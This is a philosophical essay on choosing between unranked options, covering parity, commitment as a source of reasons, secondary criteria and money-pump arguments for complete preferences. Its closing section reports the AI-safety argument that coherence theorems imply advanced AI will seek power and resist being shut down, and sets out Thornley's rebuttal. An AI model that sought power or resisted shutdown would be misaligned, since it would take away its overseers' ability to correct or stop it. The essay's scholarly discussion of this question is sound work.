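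This is surprising, because cyclic preferences seem like a worse problem than incomplete ones. If the client prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then for each option there is another she prefers, so none is undominated. If her preferences are merely incomplete, she has at least one undominated option. Jitendranath's claim about incompleteness is therefore compatible with Sen's standard only if a justified choice has to be more than permissible. That may well be so, because Sen's standard permits the client to take A but gives her no reason to choose it over B.

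### Eligible options and the will

Raz accepts that reasons often leave this second question open, so the will has to select among the eligible options. In his example, someone can have a pear or a banana for dessert. The reasons for the two are incomparable, and both are eligible. She takes the pear because she wants it. Raz even says that, given what she wants, taking the banana would be irrational.

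Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, reconstructs Raz's argument for this view. It starts from what Raz calls the Basic Belief, that people usually have several options, any of which they could reasonably take or leave. If one option were always best, people would not have this freedom, and exact ties are too rare to account for it. So, on this argument, incomparable options must be eligible. Chang replies that the Basic Belief doesn't explain why the options are eligible, and that someone who thinks a justified choice always depends on a comparison can also accept the belief. For example, people could have so many eligible options because many options are on a par.

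Chang also objects to what Raz says about the will. This objection is the first of three arguments in *Hard Choices* against the possibility of choosing rationally between incomparable options. People facing hard choices sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options, and Chang asks how wanting the pear could support that conclusion. If the want was relevant from the start, the person already took it into account in finding the fruits incomparable, so using it to justify taking the pear counts it twice. She might as well count twice the fact that the banana would remedy her potassium deficiency. If the want was not relevant, bringing it in replaces the original choice with a different one, in which the pear is better and the fruits are therefore comparable.

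This is a good objection to treating the want as an extra reason. But Chang thinks Raz probably had something weaker in mind, the kind of want that accompanies every action, including handing your wallet to a robber. Such a want is like an intention. It adds nothing in favour of the pear, but once the person has it, she would be inconsistent to reach for the banana without some reason to change her mind. On this reading she counts nothing twice. She also can't use the want to show that the pear was the better choice, so Raz has to say that people who conclude they chose the better option are mistaken, or that their options were comparable after all.

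Chang also objects that the weaker reading treats incomparable options just like equally good ones. But Raz does distinguish them. In a passage that Boot quotes, he says that it doesn't matter which of two equally good options we take, but that the choice between incomparable options is still significant. We may take either option in both cases, but what we stand to lose is different.

### Picking and plumping

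The term *picking*, for taking one of several equally good options, goes back to a 1977 article by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. As Chang explains it, a person picking between two tins of soup has a reason to take one, such as wanting soup, but no reason to take it over the other. Picking is still rational, because the person has sufficient reason to take either.

Chang contrasts this with *plumping* between incomparable options, which falls outside rational agency. The contrast belongs to Chang's second argument, that each way in which options can relate in value should have its own fitting response:

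| How A and B relate | What the reasons support | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | Most reason to take A | Choose A |
| Equally good | Sufficient reason to take either | Pick |
| Incomparable | Neither most nor sufficient reason to take either | Plump |

*Hard Choices* illustrates plumping with Sartre's student. According to Sartre, no reasons or values exist before the student chooses, so reasons cannot guide him. Chang thinks choices of career, home and marriage are different, because people make them as rational agents. If people can only plump between incomparable options, the options in these choices must be comparable.

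The conclusion depends heavily on the third row of the table. If A and B are incomparable, the client has no more reason to take A than B, but it is less clear why she would lack sufficient reason to take either. A's salary still counts in its favour, whether or not anyone can weigh it against B's working environment. She can take A because of the salary, just as the shopper takes a tin because she wants soup.

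Chang's own account of plumping makes the third row harder to accept. In the 2012 article, plumping is something people do unintentionally and for no reason. Chang says it might be like grabbing a branch while falling down a cliff, throwing a computer across the room in frustration, or taking the long way home for no reason. None of these seems to describe someone taking up a legal career. Chang concludes that hard choices don't involve incomparable options, since people could only plump between such options. But we could equally conclude that people can do more than plump when options are incomparable. Someone who spends a month comparing two contracts and then signs one for the pay has acted intentionally and for a reason, whichever theory of value is correct.

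### Does a justified choice need a comparison?

In a third argument, Chang asks what could make it rational to choose one of two incomparable options, given that there is no conclusion about how they relate overall. The obvious answer is that the chosen option is not worse than the other, but *Hard Choices* argues that "not worse" is ambiguous. It can be a conclusion from comparing the options, as when someone finds that they are equal. It can also be true merely because no comparison succeeded. For example, the number four is not less tasty than a plate of fried eggs, but only because numbers have no taste. The example shows how little "not worse" can mean, although Chang treats it as a separate kind of failure because tastiness doesn't apply to numbers at all.

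Boot answers that a person choosing between incomparable careers can still conclude that A is better on salary, that B is better on working environment, and that neither is worse overall. She can also reject the badly paid career C from the chaining argument, because comparison shows that it is worse than both A and B. Boot also finds that Chang was inconsistent in a 2005 article, where she first said that either choice between incomparable options is rationally permissible, and two pages later denied that reason gives any answer about whether it is.

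In the 2012 article, Chang traces Raz's view to a mistaken analogy with law. Brushing your teeth is legal by default because no law addresses it. But the standards of practical reason apply to every intentional action, so Chang thinks an action cannot be justified merely because it breaks none of them.

The point about defaults is fair, but Raz's condition is stricter than a default. *Hard Choices* describes him as requiring a reason for the chosen option and no overall reason against it. A career that the client had no reason to take would fail this test even if nothing counted against it. Raz and Chang disagree about whether a reason is sufficient when it merely hasn't been defeated, or only when a comparison has shown that it is at least a match for its rivals. The weaker requirement seems enough to settle whether the client may take A. Under a stronger one, she couldn't rationally take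 either job, even though she would still have to do something by Friday.

### What parity leaves unchanged

Chang hoped that parity would make hard choices rationally justifiable where incomparability would not. Boot's main argument is that parity makes no difference. If the careers are on a par, neither is worse, so the client may take either. Neither is better, so she isn't rationally required to take a particular one. They are not equally good, so it does matter which she takes. All three statements are also true if the careers are incomparable. The choice is open because none of the three ordinary relations ("better", "worse" and "equally good") holds between the careers, and parity by definition excludes all three. Boot compares this to an untreatable disease, which doesn't become curable when doctors explain it differently.

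The argument seems right about the reasons the client has before she chooses. It also applies to vagueness, at least when neither career is definitely better and they are not definitely equal. Even then, Broome's degrees of permissibility would allow her to say that one choice was more permissible than the other. The argument doesn't apply if there is a hidden ranking, because then one career is better and the client hasn't found out which. Chang's remaining reply is that when options are on a par, a person can give herself a new reason by committing to one of them. But that reason would come from the commitment, and parity would at most make it possible. Boot sees no difference between this and Raz's appeal to the will.

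Boot is not very troubled by the gap in justification when people choose for themselves, since they usually manage to decide and such choices leave them free to shape their own identities. He is more worried about collective decisions, such as choosing between a policy that promotes economic growth and one that is better for the environment. A group often has no shared will that could settle the matter, and those who lose may want a reason why their preferred policy was rejected.

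Voting doesn't provide that reason and can also produce a cycle. Three voters may rank three policies so that a majority prefers the first to the second, a majority prefers the second to the third, and a majority prefers the third to the first. The group then has no undominated policy. A majority vote between only two policies can't produce a cycle, but Boot points out that the choice still lacks a justification, because the number of votes for a policy doesn't show that the reasons for it outweigh the reasons for the other.

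### Why deliberate if both options are permissible?

If the client knows that she may take either career, it is unclear why she should keep thinking about it. Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, argues that most theories of unranked options cannot explain why she should. He first separates three ways a decision can be hard. Agreeing to lose an arm to save your life is emotionally hard, even though it is obvious what to do. Stepping into a cold shower takes willpower. Deciding whether to file a joint tax return with your spouse can take a lot of thought, though few people find it painful.

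Choices between unranked options are often emotionally hard, but Tenenbaum credits Chrisoula Andreou with a compelling argument that this kind of hardness is not distinctive of them. Someone who must either visit an ailing aunt or help a brother with a newborn will have regrets whatever she does. A parent who has to leave a dying grandmother behind to save the children from the Nazis will also be devastated, even if the right choice is clear. People can sometimes avoid giving up either of two unranked options by taking them in turn, such as sorbet tonight and pie tomorrow, but this seldom works for careers.

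Tenenbaum illustrates a puzzle about the need to deliberate with Mary, an academic whose colleagues ask her for advice about early retirement. She looks carefully at each case and always finds that retiring and staying on are on a par. When her own turn comes, she has no reason to think she is different from them, so she is practically certain that her options are on a par too. Yet it would be bizarre for her to pick one without deliberating.

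Tenenbaum thinks the possibility that Mary is wrong about her options explains at most why she is allowed to deliberate, not why she should, and that it doesn't fit what she would deliberate about. An investor who is already fairly sure that government bonds are a better investment than bitcoin will mostly check for errors in the calculations or unreliable sources, whereas Mary will think about her grandchild, her students and her savings, just as she would if she had no idea how the options compared. Calling the options roughly equal, vague or on a par also doesn't explain why she should deliberate, since each description implies that she may choose either one.

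Tenenbaum argues that a choice is rational only if the person's reasons for making it are what make it right. He calls this the "Kantian condition", after Kant's view that an action has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. For example, a menu might offer asparagus soup that is tasty and healthy, raw broccoli that is healthier but not tasty, and a cheese soufflé that is tastier but not healthy. A diner can reasonably order the soup because she wants something both tasty and healthy. If her only reason is taste, the soufflé is the better choice, and if it is health, the broccoli is.

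Mary can learn from her experience with her colleagues only that there is some good way of choosing to retire and some good way of choosing to stay, not whether her own reasons are good. If she retires to become an Olympic fencer and has no talent for fencing, she has chosen badly. If she retires to spend more time with her family in Minnesota while still having enough money to live on, but the university would have let her work from there, staying would have given her as much time with her family and more money. But if she retires to write a novel, and the job would never leave her enough time for it, her reason is a good one. She has to deliberate to find out which of these cases hers resembles.

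Tenenbaum admits he may have no conclusive argument for the Kantian condition. He supports it with the example of Jeri, who lets an excellent planner choose a career and a spouse and never learns the grounds for the planner's decisions. Something seems wrong with living like that, even if the planner is always right. The example is persuasive, but it doesn't show that Jeri does anything impermissible. Similarly, a diner who orders the soup only for its taste has reasoned badly, but she still gets a meal she could reasonably have ordered. It seems better to say that an option can be permissible even when someone's grounds for taking it are poor. Ordinary ignorance also explains part of Mary's need to deliberate, since she hadn't read the university's emails about flexible working.

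With that adjustment, the Kantian condition helps with the friend's second question. If the client says she took career A for the salary, she hasn't shown that A is better than B, but her reason is sound because A does pay more. If she says she took A for the working environment, she is mistaken, because B's is better. Reasons can therefore guide a choice between unranked options, and other people can criticise that choice, even though no reason settles which option to take.

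### When may a person select arbitrarily?

Many philosophers assume that people should not make hard choices arbitrarily. Costella (2024), in *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends*, attributes this to what is at stake. On her account, a choice is hard when the person has no overall reason to take one option over the other and the options are ultimate ends. A choice between desserts would not normally qualify, even if the diner can't rank them. The account also covers some choices that discussions of hard choices usually leave out, including transformative choices, which may change what a person cares about, and aspirational choices, in which a person tries to acquire new values.

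Costella argues that plumping is impermissible in a hard choice but that picking is legitimate. This departs from Chang, who reserves picking for options that are equally good. If picking means what it does in Chang's 2012 article, the client may take career A because of its salary, even though she has no reason to take it over B, but she may not take it for no reason. A coin toss is harder to classify. If she identifies the reasons for each career before tossing the coin, she still has a reason to take whichever job comes up. If she tosses it before reading either contract, she doesn't yet know whether she has a reason to take that job.

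## Can committing to an option give a reason to choose it?

The reasons the client has weighed so far existed before she chose. Career A's salary, for example, counted in its favour whatever she decided. Chang thinks that when these reasons don't settle a choice, people can create new ones. If the client commits to the financial security that A offers, she may come to have most reason to take A, even though her earlier reasons favoured neither career. She could then tell her friend why she took A rather than B.

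### Reasons people find and reasons they make

Davia's *A Defense of Hybrid Voluntarism* describes three main answers philosophers have given to the question of what makes a fact a reason for someone: a truth about reasons that doesn't depend on anybody's mind, the person's desires, or an act of the person's will. Chang thinks that reasons don't all have the same source. In *Hard Choices*, "given reasons" come from facts about value or from desires, and "will-based reasons" come from the person's own will. *Hybrid voluntarism* is the view that people have reasons of both kinds. A person can create a will-based reason only when her given reasons leave the options on a par, and she does so by committing herself to some feature of one option.

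The same fact can be a reason of both kinds. A's salary is a given reason to take A, and if the client commits to financial security, it becomes a will-based reason as well. For Chang, this second reason did not exist when the client compared the careers, and the client changed what she has reason to do by committing. Chang therefore distinguishes this case from the similar-looking double counting she objects to in Raz's example of the pear.

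This view is appealing partly because it explains why rational people lead such different lives. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, notes that some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or take up scuba diving. Chang doubts that their psychology and surroundings fully explain these differences, because the careers also seem to express who they are.

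In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) explains commitment with the example of Harry, who is $50 short of the price of a theatre ticket. If Harry is your barista, you may have reason to tip him well, but not to buy his ticket or give him a kidney. If you have committed to him as your partner, you may have reason to do both. Unlike a promise, this commitment doesn't require anyone else to know about it.

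Chang argues that committing is willing something to be a reason, because more ordinary states of mind cannot account for the change. Committing is not believing, because two people in exactly similar relationships, with the same evidence, could reasonably differ over whether to commit but not over whether to believe that the relationship has special value. It is not wanting, because people can decide to commit but cannot decide to want something, and a man with no desire to exercise may still be committed to his morning calisthenics. It is not intending, because someone who intends to cut off his thumb at noon doesn't gain a reason to do it by intending it.

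Trying to create a reason by willing it may not succeed. Chang compares it to stipulating what a word means, and people who do either presuppose that it can succeed. But presupposing success doesn't show that it is possible, since people who cast spells also presuppose that spells can work. Stipulation works because a word's meaning depends on how people decide to use it, and the dispute is over whether reasons depend on the will in the same way. Chang's *Do We Have Normative Powers?* adds that social practices, general principles, human interests and values cannot adequately explain how people create reasons by willing.

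Harry's case is better evidence, because people's reasons do seem to change when they commit to each other. But much of that change could come from their shared history and from what each has led the other to expect. Chang says that you could commit to Brad Pitt while alone in your living room. That commitment would involve no shared history or expectations, so it is hard to believe it would give you a reason to donate a kidney to him.

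### Committing and drifting

A person can also *drift* into an option, which for Chang means choosing it intentionally without putting herself behind any of its features. Someone may drift into law because it is the safest path or because it will please her parents. Chang counts both committing and drifting as rational, since neither goes against the person's given reasons, but the two leave her with different reasons afterwards.

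Suppose two clients take career A. One commits to financial security, and the other drifts into the job to please her parents. A year later, the employer in career B renews its offer with a better working environment, raising that score from 10 to 11. At a salary weight of 0.4, B now scores 8.6 and A scores 7. At a weight of 0.6, B scores 7.4 and A scores 8, so the careers are still unranked. The drifter would not be making a mistake either way. The committed client has an additional reason to stay, and if it is strong enough, leaving would be a mistake. Her commitment may also give her a reason to accept a dull but well-paid assignment that the drifter could turn down.

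If B's environment score rose above 12.5, B would be ahead at every weight. Leaving aside the cost of moving, both clients should then choose B, because will-based reasons count only when given reasons leave the options on a par.

In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes choices that change people through their later effects from choices that change people as they make them. A few years in the job might change both clients, but only the one who committed changed when she chose.

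Whether a commitment settles the choice depends on how strong the new reason is. As the small improvement test shows, a slight extra reason doesn't settle a hard choice. B began one point ahead of A at a weight of 0.4, so the commitment has to be worth more than one point to favour A at that weight. Chang says only that a person *may* end up with most reason to take one option. If all her reasons together still leave the options on a par, she can create more. But it is unclear what determines the strength of a reason created by willing. If the client can make it as strong as she likes, committing to A is hard to distinguish from deciding to take A, but if she can't, committing may leave the choice as hard as before.

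### Has the problem only moved back a step?

If nothing favours committing to A's salary over committing to B's working environment, the choice of commitment seems as arbitrary as the choice of career was. Tenenbaum raises this as a problem about deliberation. Suppose someone is deciding whether to make herself into a tax accountant or a landscaper. If given reasons favoured accountancy, it would be the better choice and the two careers would not be on a par. If she relies on created reasons instead, she needs some basis for creating them, so she can't be weighing reasons in the ordinary way when she decides what to commit to. Tenenbaum doubts that created reasons explain why hard choices call for deliberation, but he doesn't conclude that people cannot create reasons.

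Chang accepts that reasons need not compel a commitment. It may be perfectly rational either to commit to Harry or not to, and in that sense the commitment is up to you. Chang emphasizes that by committing, you take an active part in determining what you have most reason to do.

An arbitrary first choice also doesn't make later choices arbitrary. Two friends may pick one of two equally good cafés for no reason, but once they have agreed to meet there, each has a good reason to go there. A commitment could create reasons in the same way. However, the friends' reasons come from their reliance on each other, while Chang holds that a commitment creates reasons even if no one relies on it.

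Even so, the friends cannot say why they agreed on that café rather than the other one. The client is in a similar position. She can cite her commitment to explain why she took A, but if her friend asks why she committed to salary, she can say that salary matters. Working environment matters too, and she knew both when she was undecided.

### Can people justify whatever they like?

If people can create reasons by willing them, they may seem able to justify anything. Philosophers call this a bootstrapping problem. Chang similarly objects that Kantians who trace all practical reasons to the will have trouble explaining why people can't will themselves reasons to maim and murder. In hybrid voluntarism, given reasons limit what a commitment can justify. Chang allows that someone could commit to a project of serial murder, but the commitment could not justify it because given reasons count decisively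 against murder. Likewise, the client can't justify taking the badly paid career C by committing to it, because C is worse than both A and B.

In *An internalist approach to hard choices*, Wang objects that a person who makes a mistake can still sometimes turn what she merely desired into what she ought to do. The mistake might be about her given reasons. Suppose the client believes that A scores 10 on salary when it scores 8. B is then better at every weight she accepts, but she thinks the careers are on a par and commits to A. Chang can reply that her commitment didn't justify taking A, because the careers were not in fact on a par. This reply prevents the bootstrapping, but it also means the client can't tell from her commitment alone whether she has a new reason.

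Wang also doubts that Chang gives people a very active role, because they can't control whether their given reasons run out. Wang thinks they also can't control whether they use their power to commit when that happens. The first point is true of any choice, because nobody controls all the circumstances in which they choose. The second conflicts with Chang's claim that people can decide to commit. But if no reason can guide that decision, it is unclear how much control it involves.

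Self-deception is a more practical worry. Chang allows commitments to be unconscious, as when someone notices after a few years that more and more of her plans involve Harry. The client might therefore take A on a whim and later sincerely say that she had been committed to financial security all along. Neither she nor her friend could easily show that she had not been.

### Can a commitment bind if people can drop it?

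Chang says that a person can undo a commitment later, "even in the next moment", if she can no longer put herself behind it. This makes a commitment different from a promise, and from what decision theorists call a resolute choice, in which a person adopts a plan and is then bound by it. The client could commit to salary on Monday, give that up on Tuesday and commit to working environment on Wednesday without acting irrationally, so it is hard to see what Monday's commitment achieved.

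Part of Chang's answer is that commitments can have exit costs. Someone who commits to a partner may promise to marry him, and after a divorce she may have a reason to pay alimony. But that reason comes from the promise and the marriage.

A better answer is that a commitment, while it lasts, can give someone a reason to do what they would rather not do. Chang describes a bachelor who has no desire to care for a dead relative's child but commits to raising the child as his own. While he is committed, he has a reason to get up in the night even though he would rather sleep. If the commitment ended whenever he stopped feeling like keeping it, he would lose that reason on the nights he wanted to stay in bed.

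In the 2013 chapter, Chang calls a commitment a kind of internal pledge or binding of oneself, while *Hard Choices* says that commitments do not bind a person in the future. These descriptions are consistent if a commitment gives someone reasons to act while it lasts, but no reason to keep it. Such a commitment is less than most people mean when they say they are committed to a partner.

### Deliberating until a preference forms

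Luke Elson (2022), in *Incommensurability and Agency*, observes that house hunters don't usually stop deliberating when they conclude that their remaining options are unranked, and may even reconsider after picking one. They may be trying to do what Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls *resolving* a hard choice, which means deliberating until one forms a preference where one had none, without any change in what one knows. Tossing a coin selects an option but doesn't resolve the choice, because the person still has no preference. Wang doesn't think every hard choice needs resolving, and considers it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

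Wang's internalist theory bases reasons on desires. Like Rabinowicz, Wang traces hard choices to several permissible rankings, which in her theory come from different ways of combining a person's desires. The person resolves the choice by moderating the strength of those desires.

For example, the client may think about the life she wants and find that she no longer accepts salary weights below 0.52. A scores higher than B at every remaining weight, so she now prefers A. This avoids the puzzle about how willing creates a reason, since her reasons have changed with her desires. It also avoids the question of how strong the new reason is, because she only has to give up the weights at which B scored at least as high as A.

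But Wang's account also doesn't justify the client's change in how much she cares about money. Any reason she had for the change should have counted in her original comparison, and without one, nothing favoured this change over one that would have led her to B. Wang doubts that current machines could change their objectives in this way, but says that people remake themselves when they resolve a hard choice. That fits many people's experience of large decisions, though it doesn't show that one direction of change is better justified than the other.

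### Reasons that come from carrying out a choice

Tenenbaum finds some truth in voluntarism without supposing that people have a special power to create reasons by willing them. His Kantian condition requires a person to choose for the reasons that make the choice right. He adds that people's ends are never fully specific, and that people make them more specific as they pursue them.

Mary, the academic considering early retirement, may have a good reason to retire if all she has in mind is more free time for other projects. But if she then spends that time with her family, working from Minnesota would have been better.

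If Mary retires to write a novel, that end will guide how she arranges her retirement. For instance, she may have a reason to keep her mornings free that she would not have had if she had retired to travel. Tenenbaum says that choices do create reasons in this sense. This is much less mysterious than the process Chang describes, since anyone writing a novel has a reason to write the next chapter. But these reasons arise from pursuing the end, so they can't have guided Mary to choose it.

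### A second criterion for when the first runs out

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people can choose rationally without resolving conflicts between their values. They first find the *admissible* options, those that are best on at least one of the rankings they accept. If there are several, they use a secondary criterion to select among them. One of Levi's examples is security, which favours the option whose worst result is least bad. Football leagues similarly use goal difference to separate teams with the same number of points.

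Levi's test for admissible options is stricter than Sen's test for undominated ones. Suppose the client could also take career D, which scores 7.2 on both salary and working environment, and therefore 7.2 overall at every weight. D beats A at a weight of 0.4 and beats B at 0.6, so neither is better than D at every weight she accepts, and Sen's test permits it. But at each of those weights, either A or B scores at least 7.5, so D is never the best of the three and Levi's test rules it out. This has a good rationale, since the client would reject D whichever acceptable weight she finally settled on.

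The client could apply security by comparing each career's lowest score across the weights she accepts. A and B both have a lowest score of 7, so she needs another criterion, such as which job would be easier to leave. She might wonder why ease of leaving wasn't part of her original comparison if it matters. A follower of Levi can answer that it matters only enough to select among admissible options, just as goal difference only separates teams that are level on points. The problem is harder if security favours one career and ease of leaving favours the other, because her secondary criteria then conflict in the same way as her original ones.

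The combination of tests can also make her choice between two careers depend on a third, even if she never takes the third. If only A and D are available, both are admissible, and the security test selects D because its lowest score, 7.2, is higher than A's. If B is available too, D is no longer admissible, and she may take A.

### Which complaints remain

Suppose the friend complains that the client's reasons don't favour A over B. On Chang's account, the client can answer this once she has committed to A, if people can create reasons and the one she creates is strong enough. On Wang's account, she can answer it once she has formed a preference for A. Neither account gives her a reason beforehand to commit to A or to form that preference. If she takes the job first and commits to it a month later, her commitment may justify staying, but it doesn't justify having taken the job.

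A secondary criterion can justify the choice in advance, because she can adopt it before she knows which career it will select. It gives her a reason to select A, though it doesn't make A better by her main values. Tenenbaum's account doesn't answer the complaint. It requires her to have a sound reason for taking A before she chooses, and to act on that reason afterwards, but she could have had an equally sound reason for taking B.

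Tenenbaum does better if the complaint is that something irrelevant decided the choice. His condition rules out taking A because its employer comes first in the alphabet, since that is no reason to want the job. Chang requires a person to commit to a real feature of the option, such as its salary, but a passing mood may have led her to commit to salary instead of working environment. Wang requires substantive deliberation, which makes this less likely but still possible. Under Levi's rule, moods can't affect the choice once the criterion is in place, but the presence of career B can affect a choice between A and D.

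Only a shared secondary criterion ensures that people in the same position get the same result. Chang sees no fault in two similar clients committing to different careers, because people make themselves into different rational agents through hard choices. That is reasonable for people choosing for themselves, but it doesn't help an adviser who has to choose a career for someone else. On Chang's view, the adviser's wholehearted commitment to financial security would give the client no new reason to take career A.

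## Can an agent with gaps in its preferences be led into sure losses?

So far the client has chosen between two careers only once. If she faces a series of choices, she may end up with something worse than she started with, even though no step went against her preferences. Some philosophers conclude that rational preferences must be complete.

### The money pump

The original version of this argument concerns circular preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, so a trader can bring her back to A with less money, making her a *money pump*. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that gaps in a person's preferences expose her to losses too. He counts a loss against her preferences only if she knew in advance every offer she would get, because anyone can lose to a trader who knows more.

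Chang suggested the version for gaps in 1997. Suppose the client holds a contract for career A. Let A-minus be the same career with its salary score cut from 10 to 9.5. It is worse than A at every weight, but she can't rank it against B. At a salary weight of 0.4 it scores 6.8 and B scores 8, while at 0.6 it scores 7.7 and B scores 7. She knows that she will face these choices:

1. She can keep A, which ends the series, or swap it for B.
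2. If she now has B, she can keep it or swap it for A-minus.

She doesn't prefer A to B or B to A-minus, so her preferences allow her to swap A for B and then B for A-minus. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with half a point less salary than if she had done nothing.

If A and B were tied, she would prefer B to A-minus and refuse the second swap. Gustafsson points out that a gap matters in practice only because it can remain when one option is made slightly worse. Relabelling all the ties in someone's complete, well-behaved preferences as gaps would make her no easier to exploit.

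### Being permitted to lose and being required to

The client may make both swaps, but she doesn't have to. She can keep A, or swap it for B and keep that, and neither is a loss. Gustafsson calls a money pump *forcing* if rationality requires the person to go along with it at every step, so this one is non-forcing. The trader also can't count on making money, because the client may stop after swapping A for B.

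Still, if the client does end up with A-minus, she seems to have made a mistake somewhere. Gustafsson blames the first swap. When she gets the second offer, A is no longer available and she doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so he sees nothing irrational in taking A-minus. But in the first swap she gave up A, which she prefers to A-minus. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually does later, so the first swap is irrational even if she goes on to keep B.

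This leads him to a principle of precaution, which says that a person should not give up an option if she would then have to choose between a worse version of it and something she doesn't prefer even to that worse version. A client who follows this principle keeps A and so avoids the two-step pump. But Gustafsson uses the same principle to construct a longer pump that is forcing.

Let A-double-minus be career A with a salary score of 9, and B-minus be career B with an environment score of 9.5. The client starts with A and knows she will get four offers in this order. Accepting any offer ends the series, and if she refuses them all, she keeps A.

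1. A-minus
2. A-double-minus
3. B
4. B-minus

She works backwards from the last offer, where she can't rank B-minus against A and so might accept or refuse. At the third offer, precaution requires her to take B, since refusing could leave her with B-minus. The second offer is then in effect a choice between A-double-minus and B, which she can't rank either, so she might accept or refuse that too. At the first offer, precaution requires her to take A-minus, since refusing could leave her with A-double-minus. She gives up half a point of salary even though she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

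Gustafsson says that a trader who repeats the scheme could get the client to pay a large sum just to make him go away, as long as small differences in money don't let her rank options she couldn't rank before. Oddly, a client who considered only the current offer would avoid this loss, because she would see that A-minus is worse than A and refuse it.

The argument needs several assumptions, some of which Gustafsson states as more than one principle:

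| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Gaps survive small losses | Some slight worsening of one option leaves the gap open, and the same is true of the other option |
| Backward induction | The person predicts her later choices and takes them into account, at least where she has made no irrational choice |
| No paying for what was free | It is irrational to end up, knowingly, with a worse version of something she could have kept |
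| Separability | Whether an option is rational depends only on what can still happen |
| Independence of future choices | Whether an option is rational does not depend on what she will in fact choose later |
| Decomposition | If a series of choices is irrational but her beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational |
| Invulnerability | If some possible situation would force her preferences to lead her into irrationality, those preferences are irrational everywhere |

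It must also be possible for someone to face the four offers. Most of the disagreement is about separability.

### Refusing to go back for less

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a defence in which a person who has turned down an option later refuses anything she likes less than it. In the two-step pump, a client who swaps A for B has turned down A. A-minus is worse than A, so she refuses it and keeps B.

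The rule didn't make her act against her preferences, because she didn't prefer A-minus to B. Thornley shows that the rule never does so if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can predict her later choices. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between X, which is worse than A, and Y. The rule tells her to take Y. This could go against her preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, so everything she could get by giving up A would have been worse than A. She would have foreseen that and kept A.

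The four-step pump also fails. If the client refuses B at the third offer, she will refuse B-minus at the fourth and keep A. If she refuses A-minus at the first offer, she will refuse A-double-minus at the second. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B, so she has no reason to accept A-minus as protection against something worse.

### Does it matter what she turned down?

Under the rule, what a person may choose depends on her history. Suppose two clients hold B and can swap it for A-minus. One gave up A to get B, and the other never had A. The rule permits only the second client to swap, although both are choosing between the same two careers. Gustafsson regards the first client's lost chance to keep A as a sunk cost, which should no longer matter to her.

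The rule is a form of resolute choice, since it holds the client to an earlier plan. Gustafsson rejects six versions of this idea:

- If a plan requires someone to act against her present preferences, he thinks following it is irrational when the time comes.
- If she changes her preferences to suit the plan, that suggests there was something wrong with the original ones.
- If adopting a plan makes her unable to depart from it, like Odysseus tied to the mast, she has been given an extra option that wasn't part of the problem.
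- If she has a separate, higher-order preference for being steadfast, it should already be included in her overall preferences.
- If she cares for its own sake about keeping to her plan, or about not being a money pump, he considers that irrational, because nothing she does at the second offer can bring A back.
- If she follows her plan only as long as she doesn't prefer to depart from it, he can't see what would be irrational about departing.

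The last version never requires the client to act against her preferences, and Gustafsson accepts that it would block his argument if rationality required it. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz likewise argues that nobody can exploit a resolute person but that rationality doesn't require people to be resolute. He suggests that the rationality of each choice has to be assessed separately.

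They may be right about what rationality requires, but the client can safely swap A for B if she knows she will refuse A-minus. She doesn't have to show that taking it would be irrational. Gustafsson replies that his case for precaution makes no assumptions about what she expects to do, so it applies even if she is certain she will refuse. But in the four-step pump, this would require her to give up half a point of salary to avoid a loss she knows she won't suffer. That is harder to accept than letting an earlier choice settle a later one. Sunk costs usually mislead people into taking something they now like less, and the rule doesn't do that.

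### Planning ahead

Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that a rule of this kind works in a wide range of cases. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. An *invulnerable* agent is both. A client who makes both swaps in the two-step pump is not opportunistic, though her preferences didn't compel her to lose.

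Petersen's rule applies to plans. At each point, the agent rules out any plan whose outcome is worse than that of another plan still available. It also rules out any plan that was worse than another available at an earlier point, and it may follow any plan that is left. In the four-step pump, the client rules out accepting A-minus at the start, because she can plan to refuse everything and keep A. Thornley's rule depends only on what she has already turned down. It doesn't exclude A-minus at the first offer by itself, so he also needs her to plan ahead.

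The results hold even if the agent's preferences aren't transitive, as long as they contain no cycle of "at least as good as" judgements in which one option is strictly better than the next. Petersen proves that such an agent can't be exploited if it has no uncertainty about outcomes, even when it considers each choice in isolation. This doesn't contradict Gustafsson's claim to have found a forcing pump, because in his pump the principle of precaution, combined with the client's preferences, forces her to pay.

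To be opportunistic as well, the agent has to plan. It can choose the plan that looks acceptable at each point, without considering whether it will follow through, or it can predict its later choices and work backwards. Petersen's rule works with both methods. Working backwards is not always enough if the agent ignores which plans were worse at earlier points, so the rule's dependence on history matters. A fully resolute agent avoids the problem because it picks an acceptable plan at the start and keeps to it. Petersen also extends the results to uncertain outcomes.

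### Is there a theorem that requires completeness?

People writing about AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" to argue that an agent will sometimes choose a worse option than it could have had unless it maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the numerical values it assigns to outcomes. They infer that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, and often that such systems will seek power and resist being shut down.

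Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The most often cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives the conditions under which preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility. Completeness is one of those conditions, and the theorem isn't about losses. The same is true of the corresponding theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey. "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict only a person's beliefs about probabilities, not her preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than another policy in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

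There are money-pump arguments for completeness, but they depend on assumptions that people can reasonably reject, such as separability. If Gustafsson's argument for completeness fails, his arguments for the other conditions of expected utility theory are weakened too, because they all assume completeness.

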